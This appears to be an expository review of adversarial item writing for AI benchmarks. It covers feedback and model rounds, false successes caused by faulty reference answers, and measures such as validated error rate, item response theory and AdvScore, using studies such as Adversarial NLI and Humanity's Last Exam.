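# Feedback rounds for writers of adversarial test items, and the effect of telling writers how models differ from humans

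## Adversarial item writing and what counts as a round

Adversarial data collection is a way to build test sets for AI models. People write questions that a particular model gets wrong but other people can still answer. An item is a question together with its reference answer, the one that earns the mark. The writer composes the item, the target model is the model the writer tries to defeat, and validators are the people who answer or check the item afterwards.

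Adversarial item writing exists because questions that are hard for people are often easy for machines. In quizbowl, an American academic quiz in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer, writers put the obscure clues first. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, pointed out that few people know every song in a composer's operas, while a program can easily store them all. The word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a single if-then rule can answer any question that contains it. Writing against a live model lets the writer find such giveaways and remove them.

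Wallace and colleagues collected 1,213 quizbowl questions in this way from 115 writers. Writers for Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, worked against a succession of stronger models, and a web platform called Dynabench soon offered the procedure for several tasks. The best-known recent product is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a counterpart made of everyday questions.

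### One cycle of writing

The writer starts from given material, which is a passage in reading comprehension, an image in visual question answering, and only the answer in quizbowl. Wallace and colleagues give a quizbowl example whose answer is Johannes Brahms. The first sentence of the question mentions that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces, which became the basis for the composer's Haydn variations. The target model answers Brahms by the time it reaches the word "composer". The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, so they replace the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" and add a detail about the disputed authorship of the theme. The model then answers Chopin. In the second sentence, the English title "Variations on a Theme" lets the model identify Brahms again, so the writer changes the title back to German. Both edits leave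 the question true and answerable.

Writers don't always manage to defeat the model. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), the writer questions a model about a picture until it errs or the writer has asked ten questions. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan reported on their own work as writers. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing. Working alone, they took about 26 minutes for each item that defeated the model, while pairs took 46 person-minutes and groups of three took 74.

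Validators then see the item. Wallace and colleagues mixed sixty adversarial questions with sixty from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players, who got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones. Chance could explain that difference, but the players also answered the adversarial questions earlier. So at least some writers, those who already know the craft, can write items that are much harder for models and no harder for people.

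Humanity's Last Exam ran the same cycle on a far larger scale. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models got about 13,000 of these wrong, and those went on to human reviewers. Some 6,000 became candidates, and 2,500 made the public set. A wrong answer from every model did not guarantee acceptance. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), a contributor describes a question about fairly small hyperfactorials that every model got wrong but the human reviewers rejected as too simple.

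This invented example shows how an attempt can end. The passage reads, "The library opens at nine on weekdays. On Saturdays it opens an hour later and closes at noon." The writer asks how many hours the library is open on a Saturday and gives "two" as the reference answer.

- The model answers "three", perhaps because it has carried the weekday opening time over to Saturday. Validators answer "two". This is a true success.
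- The model answers "two". The attempt has failed, and the writer rewords the question or starts again.
- The writer rewords it as "When does the library open?", still thinking of Saturday, and sets "ten" as the reference answer. The model answers "nine". The scoring software records a model error, although "nine" is at least as good an answer as "ten". This is a false success.

Scoring can also miss real successes. The platform that Romero Diaz and colleagues used gave the model credit whenever its answer shared enough words with the reference answer. By the writers' own count, 10 of their 100 items had beaten the model without the software registering it. In one, the model gave a closing time of 3:30 pm where the passage had 6:00 pm. Such mistakes waste writers' time, but they do less harm than false successes, which put bad items into the test.

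A true success is sometimes hard to tell from a false one. The same writers noticed that the model preferred short answers, and began asking for the "full location" of a television plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", while the reference answer was a mysterious island in that ocean. The writers counted this as a true success, though a validator could reasonably defend the shorter answer.

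### Why false successes are the central risk

During writing, a false success looks the same as a true one because the screen shows a wrong answer from the model either way. Writers paid for model errors earn the same for both, and a vague question takes far less work than a hard one. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are correct answers. A model that gives one when the reference answer is the other has shown no weakness, and only human answers can reveal this. Writers can also produce a false success by accident, by making a mistake in the reference answer.

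Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for any accepted question. It also had expert reviewers, but many faulty items still got through. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions and found that 668 were correct, 1,143 needed repair, and 689 remained uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose wording or reference answer had been wrong. Much of the apparent model failure on those items was therefore due to faults in the items, although the repairers used models to help audit their revisions, which may have biased some new reference answers towards the models' answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had a reference answer that was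 incorrect or physically impossible.

This doesn't prove that the prizes caused the errors, since nobody ran the same exam without prizes. Selecting questions that models fail would by itself produce many of them, because a wrong reference answer causes correct responses to be marked wrong. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, treats near-universal failure as a warning sign for this reason. Its makers sent back to experts the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly, along with 20 that every model had answered correctly. They then removed 2 of the 40 questions and revised 19.

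The obvious fix is to pay writers only after validation. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), writers earned a bonus for each item that the model got wrong and that other workers then confirmed as valid. This removes the reward for items that are merely vague. But it depends on the validators' judgment, and on a graduate-level physics question a validator may be no surer of the answer than the writer was.

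### Three meanings of "round"

Papers in this field speak of "rounds" and mean quite different things by it.

In a *model round*, the researchers retrain or replace the target model after a batch of writing, so writers target a different model in the next batch. Wallace and colleagues' two rounds were of this type. Writers first attacked a system based on text search, and later could attack either that system or a neural network. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a fuller version, in which workers write items, other workers relabel them, and the researchers train the model further on everything collected so far before the next batch starts.

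In a *feedback round*, writers learn how they did on one batch before they begin the next. The target model may stay the same.

In the third usage, "round" refers to a stage in reviewing and revising a single item. Humanity's Last Exam had "two rounds of reviews". In the first, each question received one to three reviews meant to help its contributor improve it, and in the second, the organisers and reviewers chose which questions to accept. A contributor may learn something from this, but someone who submits one question, fixes it and leaves never writes a second batch, so the procedure can't show whether the comments would have improved their next question.

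The distinction matters whenever a paper reports that items changed "over the rounds". After a model round, writers' success rate can fall even though they have become more skilful, because the model is stronger. After revision, an item can improve while its writer learns nothing. Writers can also improve without any feedback round. In the solo sessions of Romero Diaz and colleagues, the share of attempts that defeated the model rose from 0 to 44%, then 50%, then 61%. The target model stayed fixed and humans validated the items only afterwards, so the likely causes are practice and seeing the model's answers. The data cover only 49 items, and the group sessions showed no such rise, but they still give reason to distrust any claim that feedback helps if it rests on a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

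### What a writer can be told

The information that reaches writers also comes in three kinds, and they differ in what they let a writer fix.

A *judgement of past work* is a verdict on items already written, such as a reviewer's comment, a validator's rejection, or a bonus paid or withheld. It can cover validity as well as difficulty, so it is the only one of the three from which a writer can learn that an item that seemed to succeed was invalid. But it arrives late, sometimes long after the writer has moved on.

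*Live model output* arrives within seconds. The screen may show only the model's answer, but Wallace and colleagues showed its top five guesses, the point in the question at which it first got the answer right, and highlighting on the words that most influenced its guess. A writer can learn a great deal about the target model from this feedback, but can't learn whether people will understand the question.

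Writers can receive a *general account of how models and people differ* before they write any particular item. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the call that recruited contributors in 2024, offered the rule of thumb that a question is probably too easy for the best models if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand what is being asked. Romero Diaz and colleagues gave more specific advice from experience, recommending questions that depend on the whole paragraph, questions about causes and effects, and questions about something that the passage mentions several times. Such advice is easy to distribute, but it is only as good as the description of the model it is based on, which can become outdated as models change.

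Real projects tend to give writers all these kinds of information together. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had the rule of thumb, could see which models had answered their question incorrectly, and got comments from reviewers, so nobody can tell from the finished exam which kind of information helped.

### Writing against strong models

All this matters more now that the target models are so hard to defeat. In 2025, an expert who writes linguistics tasks for OpenAI spoke to Stephanie Palazzolo for The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*. He had been able to find three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two for its successor, GPT-5. This is one person's experience, and his tasks were for training models, not testing them, but test makers have met the same difficulty.

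For Humanity's Last Exam, a short-answer question qualified only if every model it was tried on got it wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a much looser requirement in May and June 2026. They gave each candidate question four times to each of five models and kept it as eligible if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. The requirements aren't strictly comparable because the exams have different aims, and the newer one is about slips on easy tasks. Still, on the finished version of the newer exam, the five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Google is now asking the public for more such questions in a contest that runs until 15 December 2026 and offers $50,000 in prizes, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

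Strong models also make false successes a larger share of what gets through. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a writer's items are faulty, that a faulty item always registers as a model error, and that the model fails a fraction *e* of the sound ones. Then the faulty share of all apparent successes is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*).

If 5% of items are faulty and the model fails half of the sound ones, about 10% of the writer's apparent successes are false. That share rises to 34% if the model fails only 10% of the sound items, and to 72% if it fails 2%. The share rises because the model improves, even if the writer is as careful and honest as before. These figures assume that the model fails every faulty item, which is a little too harsh, because a model will sometimes hit on the reading that the writer had in mind.

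Writers may also change their behaviour. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, gave writers a screen with live answers from several models and the passages that search systems had retrieved. Some wrote good, hard questions. Others used tricks that made the question ambiguous or subjective, such as asking what piece of clothing people wear underneath the shirt, which varies by culture. Of the 184 edited questions used in a competition, 73 stumped all the machines and all eight human teams, though some of those may have been difficult rather than flawed. Of the questions from experienced trivia writers, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those from college students. The trivia writers knew their community's norms for a fair question, but they also had more practice, so the difference can't be attributed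 to the norms alone.

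## How the quality and difficulty of an item are measured

Researchers have several measures for telling a difficult item from a flawed one. Each fails in a fairly predictable way, so a claim about item quality usually needs support from two or three of them.

### Validation and agreement

The simplest measure is the validation rate, the share of items that validators accept as clear and answerable. It doesn't measure difficulty, and *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) measures the two separately. Professional annotators answered 50 questions from each of several test sets. They could also mark a question "unanswerable" if they gave a reason, such as missing information or several correct options. They accepted close to 100% of the altered questions as valid but still answered some of them incorrectly, which the researchers attributed to ordinary mistakes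 such as misreading the text.

An item can pass validation even though people can't answer it. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* had two validators judge whether the picture was both necessary and sufficient to answer each question, with a third to break ties. Ten more people then answered each question that passed, and they too could reply "unanswerable". Among questions that didn't call for a yes, a no or a number, "unanswerable" was the most common answer, and a program that always gave it would have scored 9%.

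When several validators check each item, researchers can also measure how much the validators agree. The usual statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Models in the Loop*, three validators checked each item and kappa was 0.46. That is moderate agreement at best, so a single validator's verdict is rather weak evidence.

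Agreement can be low because a question is hard or because it is ambiguous. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.81 for questions from the baseline group, who simply wrote them, and 0.67 for questions from writers who had first gone through rounds of expert feedback. Nangia and colleagues think the second group's questions were harder, so more people made mistakes, but they accept that some of the disputed questions may be ambiguous. High agreement doesn't prove that the agreed answer is correct, because people who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer.

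### Validated error rate

The validated error rate is the share of written items that validators accept and that the target model gets wrong. The writers of the visual questions produced 75,669 and claimed that 33,074 of them (43.7%) beat the model. Validators confirmed 28,522 (37.7% of all questions written), so about one claimed success in seven was false. Dividing by only the valid questions would give a higher rate, so anyone comparing papers has to check which denominator each one uses.

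This rate depends on both the writers and the target model. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), crowdworkers who met the same entry requirements wrote 700 to 820 questions against each of four models. The rate was 21.4% against a model with ordinary training and 6.7% against one that had also trained on machine-made adversarial questions. The lower rate does not show that the second group wrote worse questions.

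A related measure is the average time writers take to produce a validated success. In the plain adversarial condition of *Models in the Loop*, writers took about a minute per question, but only 1.86% of the questions were validated successes, and the average time per validated success was about 81 minutes.

The target model's accuracy on the finished set is not enough to measure quality or difficulty, because a set made up of one model's errors will be hard for that model whatever its quality. On the visual questions, the target model scored 10%, while a second copy of the same architecture, trained from a different random starting point, scored 27%. Part of the apparent difficulty was therefore specific to one copy, although the researchers note that they had also tuned the second copy's settings on questions from the new dataset.

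Bad reference answers also lower accuracy, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. Random reference answers on a four-option test would lower every model's accuracy to about 25% and make the test look extremely hard. They would lower people's accuracy to about 25% too, which is why human answers are needed as a check. People scored 91% on the visual questions, against 81% on the ordinary dataset, so widespread faults can't explain the models' failure on the visual questions.

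### The human–model gap

The human–model gap is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same items, in percentage points. Different people should set the reference answers and supply the human accuracy. Nangia and colleagues had ten people answer each of about 500 questions per group. Four of the ten and the question's writer voted on the reference answer, and the majority vote of the other six counted as the human answer. A six-person majority is usually more accurate than one typical person, so the gap is somewhat larger than it would be for a typical person.

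They then recalculated the gap on only those questions where the human answers were unanimous. For UnifiedQA, the stronger of their two models, this reversed the result:

| Questions | Number | People | UnifiedQA | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all | 482 | 95.9% | 92.5% | 3.3 |
| Expert feedback, all | 464 | 92.8% | 89.8% | 3.0 |
| Baseline, unanimous | 340 | 99.1% | 96.2% | 2.9 |
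| Expert feedback, unanimous | 271 | 99.3% | 92.5% | 6.7 |

Of the four groups, the expert-feedback group had the smallest gap between human and model accuracy on all questions, but the largest on unanimous questions. Before filtering, its questions were harder for both the model and people, and these effects on the gap cancelled out. Keeping only unanimous questions almost guarantees high human accuracy, which is about 99% in every group, so the comparison then depends only on the model's accuracy.

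The filter is fair if people disagreed because the discarded questions were ambiguous. If those questions were merely difficult, the filter removed legitimate items and made people look more reliable than they are. The decision to filter matters because it removed 42% of the expert-feedback questions and 29% of the baseline ones. The samples are also small, and the difference between the model's two scores on unanimous questions is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The result for the weaker model, RoBERTa, is more secure because the expert-feedback questions had the larger gap both before filtering (12.2 against 8.7) and after it (13.9 against 7.0).

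Some test makers don't measure human accuracy at all. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, presented 100 common-sense questions in March 2026 and called them trivially easy for humans. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% correctly. Tang acknowledges that the benchmark has no formal human baseline, so the size of the gap is unknown. Three of the questions defeated all eight models on every run, and without human answers they could be either the best questions in the set or faulty ones. (Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results table counts 300 responses per model, which makes three.)

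Human data exists for the online puzzle that one BrainBench category builds on, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" when given two buttons, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Guessing would give 50%. On Tang's five questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 73%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models answered without fixed options. But more than a quarter of people failed a question that was supposed to be obvious to everyone, which is a good reason not to assume an item is easy for people without testing it.

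### Partial-input baselines

A model can also answer correctly for the wrong reason. Datasets often contain artefacts, which are accidental patterns that let a model find the answer without the intended reasoning. To detect them, researchers give a model only part of each item. If a model scores well above chance without seeing the question, the rest of the item contains artefacts.

Nangia and colleagues trained and tested a model on incomplete versions of their four-option questions. Given the passage and the options but no question, it scored 69.9% on the baseline group's items and 52.0% on the expert-feedback group's. Presumably the baseline writers often wrote only one option that matched the passage. Given the options alone, the model scored 34% to 36% in all four groups, where chance is 25%. Length explains much of the margin over chance, since wrong options tended to be shorter than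 right ones, and a rule based only on length scored 32% to 34%.

Scores from answer options alone are harder to interpret with current models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 56% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed them picking the odd one out, but more often they recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where its answer was right and 9% of those where it was wrong. A model that reconstructs the question from four options is using knowledge that the item was meant to test. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, even though it passed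 three standard checks, because it may not be what produced the model's answer.

Reading a model's reasoning helps with repairing an item. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model shown only the options, without the question, chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer.

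*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three models answer each item without the question and takes their majority vote, because single models gave noisier results. The paper also reports that items models can answer from the options alone are much easier than other items when models see the question too, whereas items with an actual shortcut are, if anything, slightly harder. Deleting every item that a model can answer without the question would therefore probably remove many that are easy but sound.

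A partial-input score near chance is no proof of quality, since the test with random reference answers would get one too.

### Item response theory

All these measures count every answerer equally. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, also takes into account who got an item right. It estimates each answerer's skill and each item's properties together, from a table of everyone's results. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

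*p* = σ(*γ*(*β* − *θ*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *β* is the answerer's skill, *θ* is the item's difficulty, and *γ* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger answerers from weaker ones. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

Sung and colleagues, who gave the example of the capital of Georgia, compare that ambiguous question with "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but fair. They expect the ambiguous question to have a discrimination near zero, because knowing more about Georgia doesn't help anyone guess which Georgia the writer had in mind. Suppose that both questions have difficulty 1, that the ambiguous one has discrimination 0.1, and that the fair one has discrimination 2. These values are invented, but the probabilities follow from the formula:

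| Skill | Ambiguous item | Hard but fair item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.450 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.982 |

Both items have an expected success rate of 50% across these five answerers, so a simple count of correct answers can't distinguish them. The strongest answerer nearly always succeeds on the fair item and the weakest nearly always fails, while skill hardly affects success on the ambiguous item.

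Stronger answerers should "fail" an item with a wrong reference answer more often than weaker ones. Sung and colleagues' version of the model can't represent this pattern because it allows only positive discrimination. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for it with simpler statistics, such as the correlation between success on one item and the total score. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 88 known bad questions among 997, no single statistic found them all. Truong, Tu and colleagues assume that a benchmark measures one skill. If it measures several, a good item can correlate negatively with the rest.

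Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a four-parameter version with a floor and a ceiling on the probability of success. From 114 models' answers to 20,986 items, they fitted each informative item twice, once assuming that a strong enough model always matches the reference answer and once assuming that it never does. They queued items for review if the second assumption fitted better. Of the top 200, 95% were mislabelled, compared with 72.5% when they ranked items by low discrimination in the two-parameter model. They used GPT-5.4 to judge which items were mislabelled, though, because people couldn't check 20,000 items. The method also needs many models, since precision among the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven.

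A more serious difficulty with adversarial items is that the best ones would look like mistakes if judged by model answers alone. Land and Bikel point out that a wrong reference answer and a very plausible wrong option can produce identical results, with weak models guessing and strong models converging on the same "wrong" answer. Good adversarial writers try to create such plausible wrong options. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which checks whether models' results on each item come in a consistent order, likewise treats its flags as a guide for reviewers and not as confirmed defects.

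### AdvScore

Sung and colleagues fit the two-parameter model to human and machine answers together, then combine the results into one number, AdvScore, in three steps.

1. **Margin.** Take the people whose estimated skill is above the human average, and average their skills. Do the same for the models. Put both averages into the IRT formula for the item and subtract the models' probability of success from the people's. This is the margin, *μ*.
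2. **Discount for disagreement.** Take the experts, meaning people more than one standard deviation above the human average. Calculate each expert's probability of success and how far these probabilities lie from their mean on average. This is *δ*, and the margin is divided by 1 + *δ*.
3. **Bonus for discrimination.** Calculate how much information the item gives about skill, *γ*²*p*(1 − *p*), and add this up over all skill levels. Call the total *T*. The bonus is *κ* = 1 − e^(−*T*), and the discounted margin is multiplied by 1 + *κ*. For the two-parameter formula *T* is simply *γ*, so the bonus depends on discrimination and nothing else.

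The whole formula is AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

Suppose the skilled people have an average skill of 2, the skilled models have an average of 0, and two experts have skills of 2 and 3. The hard but fair item then has a margin of 0.762, a disagreement of 0.051 and a bonus of 0.865, and scores 1.35. The ambiguous item has a margin of 0.050, a disagreement of 0.012 and a bonus of 0.095, and scores 0.05.

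That is the right order, but the discount did not produce it. The discount was meant to penalise ambiguity, yet it was smaller for the ambiguous item. The formula measures how much the experts' predicted probabilities differ, not whether their answers did. When discrimination is near zero, every expert gets almost the same prediction, so there is little disagreement to penalise. Sung and colleagues list the components for four real questions from their dataset, AdvQA, which show the same tendency. The two with the lowest discrimination bonus (0.50 and 0.63) also have the lowest disagreement (0.03 and 0.05). In practice, ambiguous items score low because of the margin and the bonus.

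Sung and colleagues compared four datasets. AdvQA has 182 questions by trivia writers who could see models' answers as they wrote. TrickMe contains quizbowl questions by Wallace and colleagues, FM2 has claims to judge true or false, and Bamboogle has two-step general knowledge questions. The last column shows the formula's result for the averages in the other columns.

| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Discrimination bonus | Published AdvScore | From the averages |
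|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

For AdvQA, the score works out to 0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93, or about 0.30. The published score is slightly different because it is the average of the items' scores, and an average of products isn't the product of the averages. For example, two items with margins of 0.1 and 0.3 and multipliers of 1.5 and 1.9 have scores of 0.15 and 0.57, which average 0.36, but their average margin times their average multiplier is 0.34. The first figure is larger because the item with the bigger margin also has the bigger multiplier. Rounding in the published components could also account for a difference this small. For TrickMe, Sung and colleagues give a margin of 0.13 in their running text but 0.09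 in both their table and their chart. A margin of 0.13 would lead to a score of about 0.20.

By this measure, AdvQA is the most adversarial of the four datasets, while the models did better than people on FM2 and Bamboogle. The models date from 2020 to 2024, and the scores change as newer ones are added. A bigger problem for the comparison is that different people answered each dataset. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 online participants answered AdvQA's questions, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle's, so some of the difference between the two scores may reflect who was answering.

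The formula is also less informative about single items than it seems, because every item in a dataset gets a score with the same sign. Discrimination is always positive, and the formula uses one skill value for people and one for models throughout a dataset. All the scores are therefore positive if the skilled people have the higher value and negative if the skilled models do. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, but its AdvScore is −0.365. The skilled models had the higher value on Bamboogle, so no question in it could have scored above zero, however well people did on it. Sung and colleagues instead take such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading.

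## Rounds in which the model is replaced by a stronger one

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, hoped that model rounds would produce a test that never became too easy, because researchers could always train a stronger model and collect harder items against it. The main studies of this idea date from 2019 to 2022 and used models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which current models surpassed long ago. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but figures from current models would be difficult to interpret for the same reasons.

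### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The task in Adversarial NLI is to decide whether a short passage makes a sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would mislabel. After each attempt, writers saw the probability the model gave to each label. They had to discover for themselves what confused the model, and when an attempt succeeded, they explained why they thought it had.

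In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither". The writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain, but could have tested this only by rewording the sentence and trying again.

In Nie and colleagues' first round, the target was a BERT model. For the second, they trained several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model, partly on the first round's items. They drew one copy at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. For the third, they added the second round's items to the training data.

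| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model got wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Wrong and confirmed by validators | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Mean attempts per confirmed item | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per confirmed item | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The validated error rate fell by more than half between the first and second rounds, and each success took longer. The stronger target model is the obvious cause, but Nie and colleagues also raised the limit on attempts from five to ten and increased the pay as the rounds became harder. In the third round they added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages. The fairest comparison with the earlier rounds therefore uses only the Wikipedia passages, on which the error rate kept falling.

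The table also shows that false successes made up a larger share of apparent successes after the first round, as expected against a stronger model. Validators confirmed 62% of apparent successes in the first round and 49% in each of the next two. Between the first two rounds, confirmed successes fell from about 18 to 8 per 100 items written, while unconfirmed ones fell only from 11 to 9.

Validation seems to have removed most of the bad items. A linguist who examined 500 accepted items from each round found an ambiguous or debatable label in only 3% to 4% of them. Validators agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in the first round and 83.9% in the third. But one accepted item, the statement that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", was true of the 1978 film and its 2004 remake only in 2019.

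The later items were also harder for a model that had never been a target. XLNet, trained on items from all three rounds, scored 67.6% on the first round's test items, 50.7% on the second's and 48.3% on the third's, even though its training data included far more items from the later rounds. So the writers had found weaknesses that different models shared. GPT-3, given a few examples, scored barely above chance on the dataset, and *Dynabench* (2021) reported that models were still far from human performance on the task.

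### Stronger targets and harder questions for people

A test maker also needs to know whether people find the items harder. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) collected 36,000 reading questions, 12,000 written against each of three models. The researchers trained all three models on the same ordinary dataset, SQuAD, and ran each collection as a separate experiment. No model was trained on questions that had beaten another, so "stronger" here simply means a better model. BiDAF was the weakest and RoBERTa the strongest.

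Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three validators gave the writer's answer, and dropped the others from the test sets. They then scored a randomly chosen validator on the remaining questions using F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The last two columns show the published rates multiplied together, assuming the questions they checked were typical.

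| Target | Questions that beat it | Of those, answerable | Human F1 | Answerable successes per 100 questions | Unanswerable successes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 | 52.2 | 7.2 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 | 40.2 | 6.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 | 36.4 | 7.6 |

When the target model was stronger, writers fooled it less often, and people did worse on the questions that fooled it. Human F1 was 4.8 points lower with the strongest target than with the weakest. About seven in every hundred questions writers produced were unanswerable, whichever model they faced. The share of answerable questions among those that fooled the model fell because stronger models got more of the sound questions right. There is no sign in these figures that writers became more careless.

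The fall in human F1 is harder to dismiss, because Bartolo and colleagues had already removed the questions that no validator could answer. Some of the remaining questions may still have been ambiguous. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that quality and difficulty become harder to separate as questions become more complex, and that their check will have removed some valid questions. Even so, a test maker who moves to a stronger model should measure human accuracy again.

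Questions written against a weak model quickly become outdated as tests, but they stay useful for longer as training data. After training on suitable data, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 73.2 on the questions that had defeated BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5. On questions written against RoBERTa itself, it scored 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, 39.9 after training on the BiDAF questions, and 41.0 after training on other questions written against RoBERTa. Questions aimed at a much weaker model therefore provided nearly all of the gain.

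### When retraining didn't slow the writers down

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, ran three rounds with questions about images. As in Adversarial NLI, the researchers picked a model at random from a small group for each attempt and retrained the group between rounds. This time the writers did better after the first retraining. The models got 48.9% of all questions wrong in the first round and 56.1% in the second, and the validated error rate rose from 35.2% to 49.0%. The average time per confirmed success fell from 71 seconds to 54. In the third round, which added film frames and pictures posted by internet users, the validated error rate fell to 34.4%.

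Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in the second round, that writers got better at spotting weaknesses and that the models learned little from the new training data, but they can't separate the two. Counting questions, which the models often failed, grew from 23% of a sample in the first round to 30% in the second and 35% in the third, as one would expect if writers had found a type of question that worked. Training on the first round's questions raised one target's score on that round's test set only from 17.9% to 22.9%, which supports the second explanation.

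An older model that had never been a target, and was trained only on ordinary data, scored 19.3%, 18.9% and 21.1% on the test questions from the three rounds, so the questions did not become harder for it. Writers in the second round fooled the target model faster, but the questions that fooled it were about as difficult as those from the first round.

### Why rising difficulty doesn't show that writers learned

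The validated error rate halved in one of these projects and rose sharply in the other, although the procedure was nearly the same. The writers can change between rounds along with the model. They gain practice, and some leave while others join. Those who rarely earn a bonus have the most reason to leave, and their departure could raise the error rate even if no writer had improved.

Changes in the items are also hard to interpret. Between the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the share of items that relied on numbers fell from 32% to 10%. (The running text gives 17% for the third round, but the average across rounds fits the lower figure.) Writers had fewer numbers to use, because 73% of the passages in the second round contained numbers, compared with 42% in the third. The drop therefore doesn't show that writers moved on to subtler tricks after the model learned arithmetic. Changing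 the rules for writers between rounds would add another possible cause.

Researchers could separate these causes with a fairly simple design. After several rounds, experienced writers and newcomers would each attack both the original model and the latest one. Comparing the two groups on the same model would show the effect of practice, provided the experienced group wasn't just the best of those who started. Comparing the same writers' results on the two models would show the effect of the model. None of the projects described so far did this.

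### Twenty rounds with comparison groups

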